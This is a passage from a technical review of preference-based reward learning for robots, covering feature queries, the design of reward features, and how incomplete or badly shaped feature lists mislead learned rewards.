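Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward, and its advantage over each of the others was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the improvement was small, about 2 per cent of the range. Merker and colleagues had also predicted that the explanation would reduce people's workload and that people would prefer it, but the study supported neither prediction. Some participants liked knowing what to focus on, while others found it easier to watch a movement and repair it.

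Most of the gain seems to come from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations, and the explanation itself may have contributed little. When the researchers used the demonstrations from the explanation condition without the special β values, the reward changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the special values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies this weighting, because without it the robot can't assume that people attended to the right feature. Participants' reports support this argument, because people often misidentified the neglected feature after a rollout.

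The weighting matters because people who focus on one feature become less careful about the others. In the explanation condition, the spread between participants on the unnamed features grew by up to 3.36 times. A robot that pooled all the demonstrations could wrongly infer that people don't care about those features.

People also understood the request differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than in the other conditions. On average, the distance barely changed. A clearer question would have been "How close to the laptop may I go?"

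The study couldn't show whether the method separates neglect from indifference, because the researchers told every participant that all four features mattered. If a person doesn't care about the laptop, it would be better for the robot to first ask "Does distance to the laptop matter?" than to request three demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest adding this step. It would probably save time, since Cakmak and Thomaz's participants answered feature queries much faster than they gave demonstrations.

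### Asking for a comparison instead

A person who has already struggled to demonstrate a feature may not do much better the second time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same three researchers have the robot ask comparison queries instead, so the person only has to watch and choose. The robot first sorts its features into three groups and sets its prior accordingly. For the coffee task, it might look like this:

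| Feature | Group | Belief about the weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness of the cup | Well taught | Close to 0.6 |
| Distance to the laptop | Underspecified | Every allowed value equally likely |
| Distance to the apple | Irrelevant | Close to 0 |

The robot bases its belief about well-taught features on the demonstrations. For irrelevant features, it queries a language model ten times about whether each feature matters. The more often the answer is no, the more strongly the robot keeps that feature's weight near zero.

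The usual method takes its whole prior from the demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varied freely in them, the prior will imply that the laptop doesn't matter, and the robot will waste its first few questions correcting this mistake. With the new prior, nearly all the uncertainty is about the laptop, so the information gain rule picks trajectories that differ in their distance from it.

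The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes with 20 combinations of neglected features. On average, the new prior outperformed the usual one by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, occurred after four questions in a scene where the arm carried a sharp utensil and the features neglected in the demonstrations were the distance to a person and whether the tip pointed at them.

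Much of the gain came from discarding the misleading belief about neglected features. A version that only held the irrelevant weights near zero did better than the usual method but worse than the full one. The full method also has to summarise the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution, which by itself made the results worse.

The robot can also tell people what to look at: "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." When it interprets the answer, it sets β to zero for all the other features. Another 12 people tried the old and new priors, each with and without this instruction, and answered ten questions for each of two neglected features. The new prior and the instruction improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and using both worked best.

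The instruction also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026), and it reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Contrary to two other predictions, it did not significantly improve how well people felt they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113), and people did not significantly prefer it when they ranked the four versions (p = 0.231). The result for expression may partly reflect the questionnaire, which asked whether the queries covered important parts of the task. Someone who had answered ten questions about a laptop could reasonably say that they did not.

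Comparisons were also much less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100). The difference in overall workload was not significant, and the two studies had different participants.

### How much does the neglected feature matter?

Telling people to focus on the laptop effectively turns an overall comparison into a preference about one feature. As with Peng and colleagues' per-feature answers, the robot learns which direction is better but gets little reliable information about how much the feature should count.

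Suppose the weight on the laptop feature could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, all equally likely. The person answers ten questions and always picks the trajectory that stays further from the laptop. If β is 5 and the two trajectories always differ by 1 on this feature, the robot now assigns the three weights probabilities of 3, 33 and 64 per cent. Under the model, someone with a weight of 0.2 would choose the closer trajectory 27 per cent of the time, so the robot treats ten consistent answers as evidence of a strong preference. But if the robot has told the person to look only at the laptop, they will rarely choose the closer trajectory, even if the laptop hardly matters to them.

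Overestimating one weight also affects the others, because the method limits the length of the weight vector to 1. If the laptop's weight rises to 0.9, the remaining weights can have a combined length of at most 0.44, so the cup's weight of 0.6 has to shrink. The robot may then tilt the cup to avoid the laptop, even though the person has said nothing new about the cup.

The simulations showed a similar problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the instruction helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse as the robot asked more. In the user study, the instruction still helped after ten questions. The results may differ because the simulated people could easily weigh every feature at once, so the instruction only made them leave information out. Real people may make fewer mistakes when they have less to watch.

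One participant was not sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. The researchers suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested when to do so or whether the change would confuse people. A robot could also ask a few focused questions to find the direction of a person's preference, then use ordinary comparisons to find its strength.

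The user study also gave the robot the correct groups of features from the start. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated person who ignored exactly one feature, and the robot always named the right feature, as it had in the earlier study. Neither study tested whether the robot can find neglected features in demonstrations by real people, whose attention may wander during a single movement.

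If the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected the cup's angle, it discards a good weight and has to learn it again. The opposite mistake is worse. If the robot thinks the person taught the laptop distance well when they forgot it, it starts out confident in the wrong weight. It then tells the person to focus on something else and ignores the laptop when it interprets their answers, so no number of focused questions can correct the mistake.

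## How much work does it take to design the features?

Every method described so far starts from a list of features that an engineer has written. Researchers almost never report how many hours this took, but their published formulas show what the work involves, and a few studies show how often experts get the features wrong.

### Choosing what to measure

Driving alone raises many candidates. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list eight things that may matter: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside. The seven features that Basu and colleagues used are much narrower:

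- closeness to the centre of the lane
- closeness to the edge of the road
- alignment with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right-hand lane
- not reversing

Most of these describe how the car moves rather than what the drive achieves. Knox and colleagues would object, because they want engineers to measure outcomes and let the robot work out how to achieve them. In 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, the reward encouraged a particular way of driving, such as never changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

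The advice is harder to apply when the robot is learning one person's taste. A passenger may simply like a car that stays in the middle of its lane, and then lane-keeping is part of the outcome. The engineer has to decide whether people want the behaviour for itself or only because it usually prevents accidents.

A robot that does many jobs needs a longer list of features. Bullard and colleagues studied a grocery-sorting robot with 84 features, which came from 19 broader groups.

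### Making it computable

The engineer then has to turn each idea into a number that the robot can calculate. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, did this for simulated robots that scratch an itch, wash an arm, feed a person, brush their teeth or move a weak arm. Three terms describe how the person likes to be touched:

| Term | What the robot calculates | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
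| Force | Contact force on the person | Full reward from 1.5 to 3.5 newtons |
| Speed | Distance moved by the tip of the arm, divided by time | Full reward from 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second |
| New contact | Whether the force has just risen past 0.1 newtons, after the first touch | Penalty weight of −0.03 |

The last term discourages poking. It is easy to compute in a simulator, but on a real arm, a noisy force reading that hovered around 0.1 newtons would look like a series of pokes. The task reward also uses the distance between the tool and its target, which the simulator supplies exactly but a real robot would have to estimate.

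Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots*, used features that don't have to be measured with sensors, because they are settings of the robot's own movement. The four-legged robot sits down and offers a front foot, and the features are the amplitude and frequency of the movement and the stiffness of the leg.

But the person's own shaking also affects the handshake, so what participants felt and judged differed from the intended handshake that the features described. Even in the handshakes that the robot had fitted to each participant, the actual amplitude differed from the intended one by 49 per cent on average.

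### Choosing the shape and the constants

Katz and colleagues give the following formulas for their driving simulator. Here x is the car's position across the road, v is its speed and θ is its heading. Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise distances to the other car.

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Staying in lane | exp[min((x − 0.17)², x², (x + 0.17)²)] |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)² |
| Heading | sin θ |
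| Collision avoidance | −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)] |

The numbers 0.17, 0 and −0.17 are the centres of the three lanes, and a heading of 90 degrees is straight along the road. Katz and colleagues intended higher values to be better for every feature, but the printed lane formula equals 1 at the centre of a lane and rises as the car drifts away. A minus sign is probably missing, since they also say that no feature exceeds 1 in magnitude.

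A minus sign alone would still leave a weak feature. On the line between two lanes, x is 0.085 from the nearest centre, so the feature would be exp(−0.0072), or 0.993. The penalty for driving along the line would therefore be 0.007, less than the 0.010 penalty for driving 10 per cent below the target speed. If the engineer also multiplied the squared distance by 100, the feature would fall to 0.49 on the line, and the penalty for driving there would be about 70 times as large at the same weight.

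Katz and colleagues chose the 7 and the 3 in the collision formula to represent a car whose length is 7/3 (about 2.3) times its width. But the formula squares the distances, so the zone it penalises is only about 1.5 times as long as it is wide. Matching the car's proportions would require coefficients of 49 and 9. The difference may not matter much in practice, but it is easy to overlook.

The motorway passenger example shows how much a feature's shape can matter. The original clearance feature rises linearly from 0 at contact to 1 at fifty metres. Suppose the engineer replaces it with 1 − exp(−d/10), where d is the distance in metres, and keeps the weights at 0.8 for clearance and 0.4 for speed. How much distance would the passenger now give up to drive 24 km/h faster, which adds 0.08 to the reward?

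| Distance to the next car | Straight-line clearance | Curved clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 5 m | 18.7 m |
| 10 m | 5 m | 2.4 m |
| 4 m | All of it | 1.4 m |

In the last row, the straight-line feature gives an absurd result. The penalty for closing the last four metres is only 0.064, so the car would make contact to gain the extra speed. With the curved feature, the penalty for contact would be 0.26. Both columns use a weight of 0.8, but that weight represents very different passenger preferences depending on the shape of the feature.

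The reward's shape also determines where the best value can be. Chappuis and colleagues describe a reward that is linear in the three handshake settings. Such a reward is highest at the ends of the settings' ranges, so the recommended handshakes should lie near those ends. But the recommended amplitudes averaged 4.9 centimetres, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, in a range from 1 to 10, so the printed formula is probably incomplete.

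An engineer could allow for a favourite value in the middle of the range by adding amplitude squared as another feature. With a weight of 1 on amplitude and −0.1 on its square, the reward is highest at 5 centimetres. Each setting handled this way adds another weight to learn.

### Putting the features on one scale

The three handshake settings have very different ranges. Amplitude can vary by 9 centimetres, frequency by 2.5 hertz and stiffness by 170 units. If the robot used the raw numbers and started with equal weights, it would at first treat stiffness as almost the only setting that matters, and would need to use some of its questions to correct that. Dividing each setting by its range removes the problem.

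Hinckeldey and colleagues go further and give the preference terms a fixed budget, which the terms share in proportion to their weights. If force and speed are the only terms in use and have equal weights, each gets half. Tripling the weight on force raises its share to three quarters and cuts the share for speed to a quarter. This prevents a fussy simulated person's preferences from outweighing the task, but raising one weight also makes every other preference count for less.

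The budget is supposed to be 40 to 50 per cent of the highest possible reward, but the published maximums don't quite match this. Preferences make up 50 per cent of the total in scratching and bed bathing, but only 29 per cent in the other three tasks, where the budget is 40 per cent of the task reward alone. So the same preferences count for less in feeding than in scratching.

### Removing duplicates and choosing names

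Two features can partly measure the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. The car is penalized twice for a dent but only once for injuring a pedestrian. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out harm to people, and deleting the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to objects and repairs, then dropping the repairs part.

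Some features in Basu and colleagues' list also overlap. A car that reverses fails on both the speed feature and the reversing feature, and a car in the middle of the right-hand lane scores on two features. A passenger may therefore have one reason that matches two features, which makes it harder to say which feature mattered most.

The feature names need care because people have to use them. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions only work if the engineer can explain the features to users. Their second feature is highest when the car is close to the edge of the road. If the question calls it "road edge", a passenger could reasonably take it to mean the opposite, keeping away from the edge. Most passengers would presumably give this feature a negative weight, and the answer formula as printed mishandles negative weights.

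### Checking what the list rewards

Sensible-looking features can combine badly, so the engineer has to check what behaviour they produce. Basu and colleagues' pool of questions gives an idea of how much work this can involve. Finding the best trajectory for each of 19 reward functions in each of 40 traffic situations means solving 760 planning problems. Pairing the trajectories within each situation gives 6,840 questions, which matches the reported figure of about 7,000. The researchers had screened the reward functions first because the planner alone did not guarantee sensible driving.

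A check on a reward is more useful if it doesn't depend on the reward's features. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks, and the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They deliberately kept these criteria out of the reward, so a car couldn't do well on the test merely by exploiting a badly written feature.

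Rewards that many researchers share can still fail this kind of check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained controllers for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reward. The only two raters, who also wrote the paper, judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Stronger evidence came from two simple controllers the researchers wrote, which hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned a similar reward.

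They also found a scratching robot that scored well on the Assistax task reward but at one point pressed on the person's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A language model had written the reward used to train this robot, but the hand-designed task reward didn't reveal the problem. The task reward's force term peaks at 3 newtons and then falls towards zero, which is also its value when the robot isn't touching the person. A moment of dangerous force therefore lowers the score no more than a moment without contact does.

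The separate preference reward did give this robot a low score. But its force term has a similar limitation, because it is almost zero by 6 newtons and can't fall any further. An engineer who wanted 3,000 newtons to count as far worse than 6 would need a penalty that keeps growing, or a hard limit on force.

Each check can take a lot of computing time. Hinckeldey and colleagues report that a typical training run takes about 20 minutes in Assistax and about 8.3 hours in the older simulator that inspired it, though they describe the comparison as indicative. At those speeds, fifty revisions of a reward would take about 17 hours in Assistax and about 17 days in the older simulator.

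Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which require only the reward's formula and some thought. One compares how the reward and people rank two trajectories, and others look for missing or redundant features. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also considers some of the checks impractical to do by hand, such as establishing that a reward never encourages bad driving.

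### How often do experts get it wrong?

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to published driving rewards, which did poorly. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher.

This can easily happen. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every ten metres it drives and loses 100 points for a collision. If it crashes after five kilometres, it finishes with 400 points, while a parked car has none.

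They also worked out how often a car could crash under each of the nine rewards before it would score better by staying parked. Even under the strictest, that crash rate was about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Lenient penalties also have a practical purpose, since a car penalised too heavily for crashes early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves.

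All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a linear reward, trained a car, and changed the weights or features until the driving looked satisfactory. Researchers also design rewards this way outside driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

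Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do it in one-hour sessions. The least experienced were advanced undergraduates who had taken a course, and the most experienced was a postdoctoral researcher. They worked on a small grid game in which a creature has to eat as often as possible, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. Participants chose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

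The participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53 per cent submitted one that failed to describe the task. Of the rewards, 83 per cent worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners. An engineer who tested only neighbouring corners would often have missed the fault.

The usual mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed and forget that the rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best strategy was to stand at the water and drink forever, because the creature collected 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food risked a long walk back at −1 per step. The same problem can arise when a robot sums features over a trajectory.

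Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted, meaning that they rejected a reward that would have worked much better with some other learning algorithm. This is less worrying than it sounds, because participants were competing for a bonus that depended on the algorithm they had chosen and so had little reason to care about the others.

These studies provide more evidence about bad weights than about bad features. In the grid game, the four situations were fixed and participants chose only the numbers. The preference for crashing also comes mainly from a collision penalty that is too small. A robot could correct that by asking people, who would surely choose the parked car. Comparisons can't fix a feature with the wrong shape so easily, because people's answers change only its weight.

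### How long does it take?

The papers on the driving features, the handshakes and Assistax give formulas but don't report how many hours the design work took. The studies that do give times cover only work done after the features existed. Booth and colleagues held one-hour sessions, and the experts in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* had ten minutes to get to know features that somebody else had written.

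Ratner and colleagues timed people only while they adjusted the weights on a finished list of features. The researchers describe a frustrating cycle in which a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. In their follow-up tests, handling the environments separately saved about a quarter of the time, less than in the main studies. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features.

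Nobody can say with confidence whether a typical list of features takes an afternoon or a month to design. The time probably varies a lot. The handshake features were already settings in the robot's controller, while an engineer building the Assistax terms on a real arm would also need reliable force sensing and a way to locate the person's body. A useful study would record the hours spent on each step, including time spent on features that the engineer tried and threw away.

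### What the work makes possible

Many people can use the same list of features, so the design work per person falls as more people use it. If a list took forty hours to build, that would be ten hours per person for four users and less than three minutes per person for a thousand. Katz and colleagues adapted their four features from earlier work in the same driving simulator and used them with 15 participants. Hinckeldey and colleagues apply the same preference terms to five tasks and more than 600 combinations of preferences per task, changing only the ranges and weights.

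Engineers still need to check features they reuse. The default force range in Assistax starts at 1.5 newtons, but the rewards for feeding and tooth brushing are designed around a force of 1 newton. A robot that brushes with exactly 1 newton therefore gets only about a third of the reward for force preference. This may be deliberate, since some people want a firmer touch than the task requires, but an engineer who copied the defaults might not notice the conflict.

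People can also inspect a written list of features, if the constants are published as well as the feature names. Knox and colleagues could estimate acceptable crash rates from the formulas without training any cars. They needed help from the original researchers, because only one of the ten papers they studied in detail fully specified its reward and the related settings.

The largest benefit for users is that the robot has little left to learn. Chappuis and colleagues asked each of their 25 participants for only ten comparisons. Afterwards, 19 were happy with their handshake, five were neutral and one was displeased. The study had no standard handshake for comparison, and participants' preferred settings were fairly similar, so a good average handshake might have pleased many of them too. A further test gives better evidence, because participants chose their own handshake over a slightly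 altered one 71.5 per cent of the time.

A few answers can narrow down three or four weights considerably. But the small neural network that Katz and colleagues trained to supply one extra driving feature has about 600 adjustable numbers. They asked each participant 100 questions, using 70 of the answers to train the network and the other 30 to select the best versions.

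## What goes wrong when the feature list is incomplete or wrong?

A robot with only a few weights to learn needs few answers, but this helps only if some combination of those weights describes what the person wants. If none does, the usual methods still settle on whichever combination fits the answers best. Picture a robot arm that carries coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. Its features could let the person down in four ways:

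| Failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | The person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, but the robot measures only speed and height | Add distance to the laptop |
| Wrong shape | The robot measures the distance, but an extra centimetre counts as much at two metres as at five centimetres | Rewrite the formula |
| Weight that changes with context | An empty cup may pass close to the laptop, but a full one may not | Make the feature depend on how full the cup is |
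| Preference that is not a sum | The person likes fast movement far from the laptop and slow movement near it | Add a feature that combines speed and distance |

More of the same questions will repair none of these, because the answers can change only the weights.

A missing feature is also different from an underspecified one. The robot built by Merker and colleagues can ask for more teaching about the laptop because distance to the laptop is already on its feature list. *Asking Smarter Questions* likewise assumes that someone has supplied the candidate features.

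### One laptop in two rooms

Suppose the person's true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for distance to the laptop, and they don't care about height. The robot's feature list contains only speed and height. All three features run from 0 to 1. In the first room, the laptop lies directly under the arm's path, so the arm can move the cup farther from it only by lifting the cup. Height and laptop distance therefore have the same value in every trajectory.

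The robot shows A (speed 0.7, height 0.2) and B (speed 0.6, height 0.8). B is slightly slower but much further from the laptop, and the person prefers it by 0.42. To keep the arithmetic short, let the robot already know the speed weight, assume β = 5, and consider three possible height weights:

| Height weight | Chance of answering B | Belief before | After one answer | After five such answers |
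|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.06 | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.43 | 33% | 31% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 33% | 65% | 98% |

The person made no mistakes, yet every answer made the robot more confident in a false weight. In this room the error does no harm, because the false reward gives each trajectory exactly the score that the person would give it. But then the robot moves to a room where the laptop stands on a high shelf, so that lifting the cup brings it closer:

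| Trajectory | Speed | Height | Laptop distance | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (low) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| D (high) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The robot carries the coffee right past the laptop. It predicts a 94 per cent chance that the person will choose D, but the real chance is 6 per cent.

No test in the first room could have caught this. Good test scores can be misleading even when the robot has all the information it needs, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found. They trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 simulated preferences, checked them on new pairs of the same kind, and then had simulated robots maximise them:

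| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failed behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. The test pairs resembled the training pairs, but maximising a reward leads a robot to behaviour that neither set contained.

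*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an upper limit on the damage from missing features when a robot copies its teacher perfectly on every feature it knows. If the true weights have a length of 1, as they do here, and the robot knows only some of the features, the "teaching risk" is the length of the missing part of the weights, which is 0.8 for the laptop. The robot can lose at most the teaching risk times the distance between its feature values and the teacher's. If the teacher passes the laptop on the far side and the robot passes on the near side, with the same speed and height but a laptop distance 0.5 lower, the robot loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The robot can't calculate its own teaching risk, because that requires the weight it lacks.

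A perfect demonstration doesn't make up for missing features, and can even be a poor choice. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and a learner that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go to the right-hand end and move between the last two cells, but to this learner, doing the same at the left-hand end looks identical. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour gets less reward, but a learner that picks the mirror image of this behaviour stays near the middle, where rewards are higher than at the left-hand end.

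### Would a feature query reveal the missing feature?

In the feature query of Basu and colleagues, a person asked for a reason has to choose a feature that the robot already uses, so the answer can't identify a missing one. Asked to choose between speed and height, the person with the laptop will sensibly say "height", since height kept the coffee away from the keyboard. That answer raises the robot's belief in the false weight from 65 to 77 per cent, again with β = 5 and with the absolute value around both weight and difference.

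Answering "I don't know" doesn't help either, because the robot takes it to mean that the listed features mattered about equally, and its belief in the false weight stays at 65 per cent.

The person needs to be able to answer "none of these". An engineer could add this to the answer model as one more option, which stands for everything the robot doesn't measure. When someone gives this answer, the robot should also rely less on the comparison, because a choice made for a reason outside the list is weak evidence about the weights of the listed features. Even with this option, some people will name the nearest listed feature without noticing that they care about something else.

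A relevance question might work better here. If the robot asks "Does height matter to you in itself?" and the person says no, the robot has to set the height weight to zero. It can then no longer explain why the person keeps choosing the slower trajectory. The robot still can't identify the laptop as the reason, but it can detect that something is missing from its feature list.

### How can a robot notice that no weights fit?

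*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats a low rationality coefficient, β, as a warning sign that the feature list may be incomplete or wrong. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from what the person does. If some set of feature weights makes the person's input look sensible, the robot infers a high β and learns as usual. If no set of weights does, it infers a low β and learns less from the input.

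A tiny example shows why this works. The robot knows only about height, and the cup can take three routes, at heights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the probability of the person's demonstration under different values of β, if the height weight is either 1 or −1:

| Demonstration | Candidate | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest route | Wants the cup high | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
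| Highest route | Wants the cup low | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Middle route | Either | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the person takes the highest route, the best explanation is that they are reliable and want the cup high. The middle route is never the best choice under either candidate weight, so a β of 0 explains it best. At that value, both candidates predict the same behaviour, so the robot's belief about the weight doesn't change. The person may have taken the middle route to go sideways around a laptop.

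*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and compares each demonstration with 1,500 other trajectories. The weight vectors all have length 1, because otherwise small weights would look the same as a low β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

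This takes too long while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the robot considers only how efficient the push was. It works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, and k is the number of joint forces in a push, which is seven for the arm in the experiments. Suppose ‖u‖² is 25. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 24, the person pushed almost straight towards the change that the robot measured, and β is 3.5. If a squared size of 9 would have been enough, β is only 0.22. β could be this low when someone pushes the arm away from their body and accidentally lowers it slightly. Without the low β, a robot that measures distance to the table but not to people would conclude that they wanted the cup closer to the table.

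The robot then converts β into a probability that the push concerned one of its features. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes the weights. It makes the full update that Bajcsy and colleagues proposed if the probability is near 1 and leaves the weights unchanged if it is near 0.

### Testing the warning sign

To see how β behaves in practice, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each push a robot arm carrying a cup to try to correct its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The researchers then deleted features from the robot's list and recalculated β for the recorded pushes, so the same push could count as a correction of a known or an unknown feature. Estimates of β were significantly higher for known features (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant for unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every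 push would have learned things nobody intended.

Another 12 participants then taught the robot in four tasks. The cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up with behaviour closer to the target than a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.9991), so the caution cost little. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. That is reasonable, because it had only avoided learning something false. (The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same correction study, so it counts as evidence only once.)

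The test was fairly easy for the method because the robot had learned to recognise irrelevant pushes from people who were correcting the same few features on the same model of arm. In a home, people would want things from the robot for which no one had collected examples.

The 2020 paper adds demonstrations by 12 people who guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

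| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | The right weights with a high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Stay away from their own body | A low β for every set of weights |
| Stay away from their own body, from a different starting position | A low β for some demonstrations, but a confident and false preference for avoiding the laptop for others |
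| Keep the cup close to the table | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

In the third task, some routes that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot made the same mistake as in the two-room example. Low confidence should have been the warning sign, but the robot's confidence stayed high because distance from the laptop, a feature it already knew, explained those demonstrations well. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the people who took a more direct route had ignored the laptop.

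More varied evidence can therefore reveal a missing feature that evidence from one room does not. If the robot with the false height weight also asked questions in the room with the shelf, the person would choose high trajectories in one room and low ones in the other. No single height weight predicts both, so the best estimate of β would fall.

But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when β is low, their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of how people behave. Someone with an unsteady hand might push inefficiently while correcting a feature already on the robot's list, and the robot would then ignore a legitimate correction. The method also needs hand-tuned settings, and Bobu and colleagues tested it only on simple movements with a few features.

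### Is a longer list safer?

An engineer worried about missing features might include everything that could matter. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) provides some support for this. It simulates a robot that receives orders from an imperfect person, infers from them how much weight the person gives each feature, and then acts on its estimate of what the person wants. With the right features, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes. Extra, irrelevant features slow its learning, but it still reaches the same performance. If features are missing, it can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

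Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to check whether it is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If the robot has the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order, because some set of feature weights usually makes any single order the best choice. If the two often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

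In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, by contrast, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and joint speeds improved performance dramatically, and each irrelevant input left in made it worse. The two studies' results probably differ because of how the extra features varied. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, every feature varied independently, so the robot could learn from enough orders which ones were irrelevant. In Tien and colleagues' tasks, irrelevant features tended to vary with relevant ones, as height did with laptop distance in the first room.

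A longer feature list also makes it harder for the robot to detect that a feature is missing. With more features, some set of weights is more likely to explain whatever the person does, even if they chose a route for a reason outside the list. Bobu and colleagues regard this as the method's most fundamental limitation, and expect robots with richer lists to need much more varied input to detect a missing feature.

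### Features with the wrong shape

The awkward result for closeness to the table comes from how that feature was calculated. The formula adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the movement, so the best trajectory drops to the table at once and then slides along just above it. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, as people naturally do, so their demonstrations looked careless by this measure. The robot could still work out which feature they cared about from 12 demonstrations, but maximising that feature would make it lower the cup suddenly, which none of them had asked for.

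A learned formula can also have the wrong form. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance. Both fall until the spoon reaches the mouth. Past the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

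Katz and colleagues tried to correct the shape of hand-designed features by adding a learned one. Their reward for driving kept the four formulas for lane, speed, heading and collisions, and added the output of a small neural network as a fifth feature. For each of 15 drivers, they trained the network on answers to the active questions and then predicted the driver's choices in 75 new pairs. The fifth feature improved accuracy by 2 to 21 per cent for every driver except user 3. The gains were small for drivers whose choices the original features already predicted well, and those features had predicted user 3's choices best.

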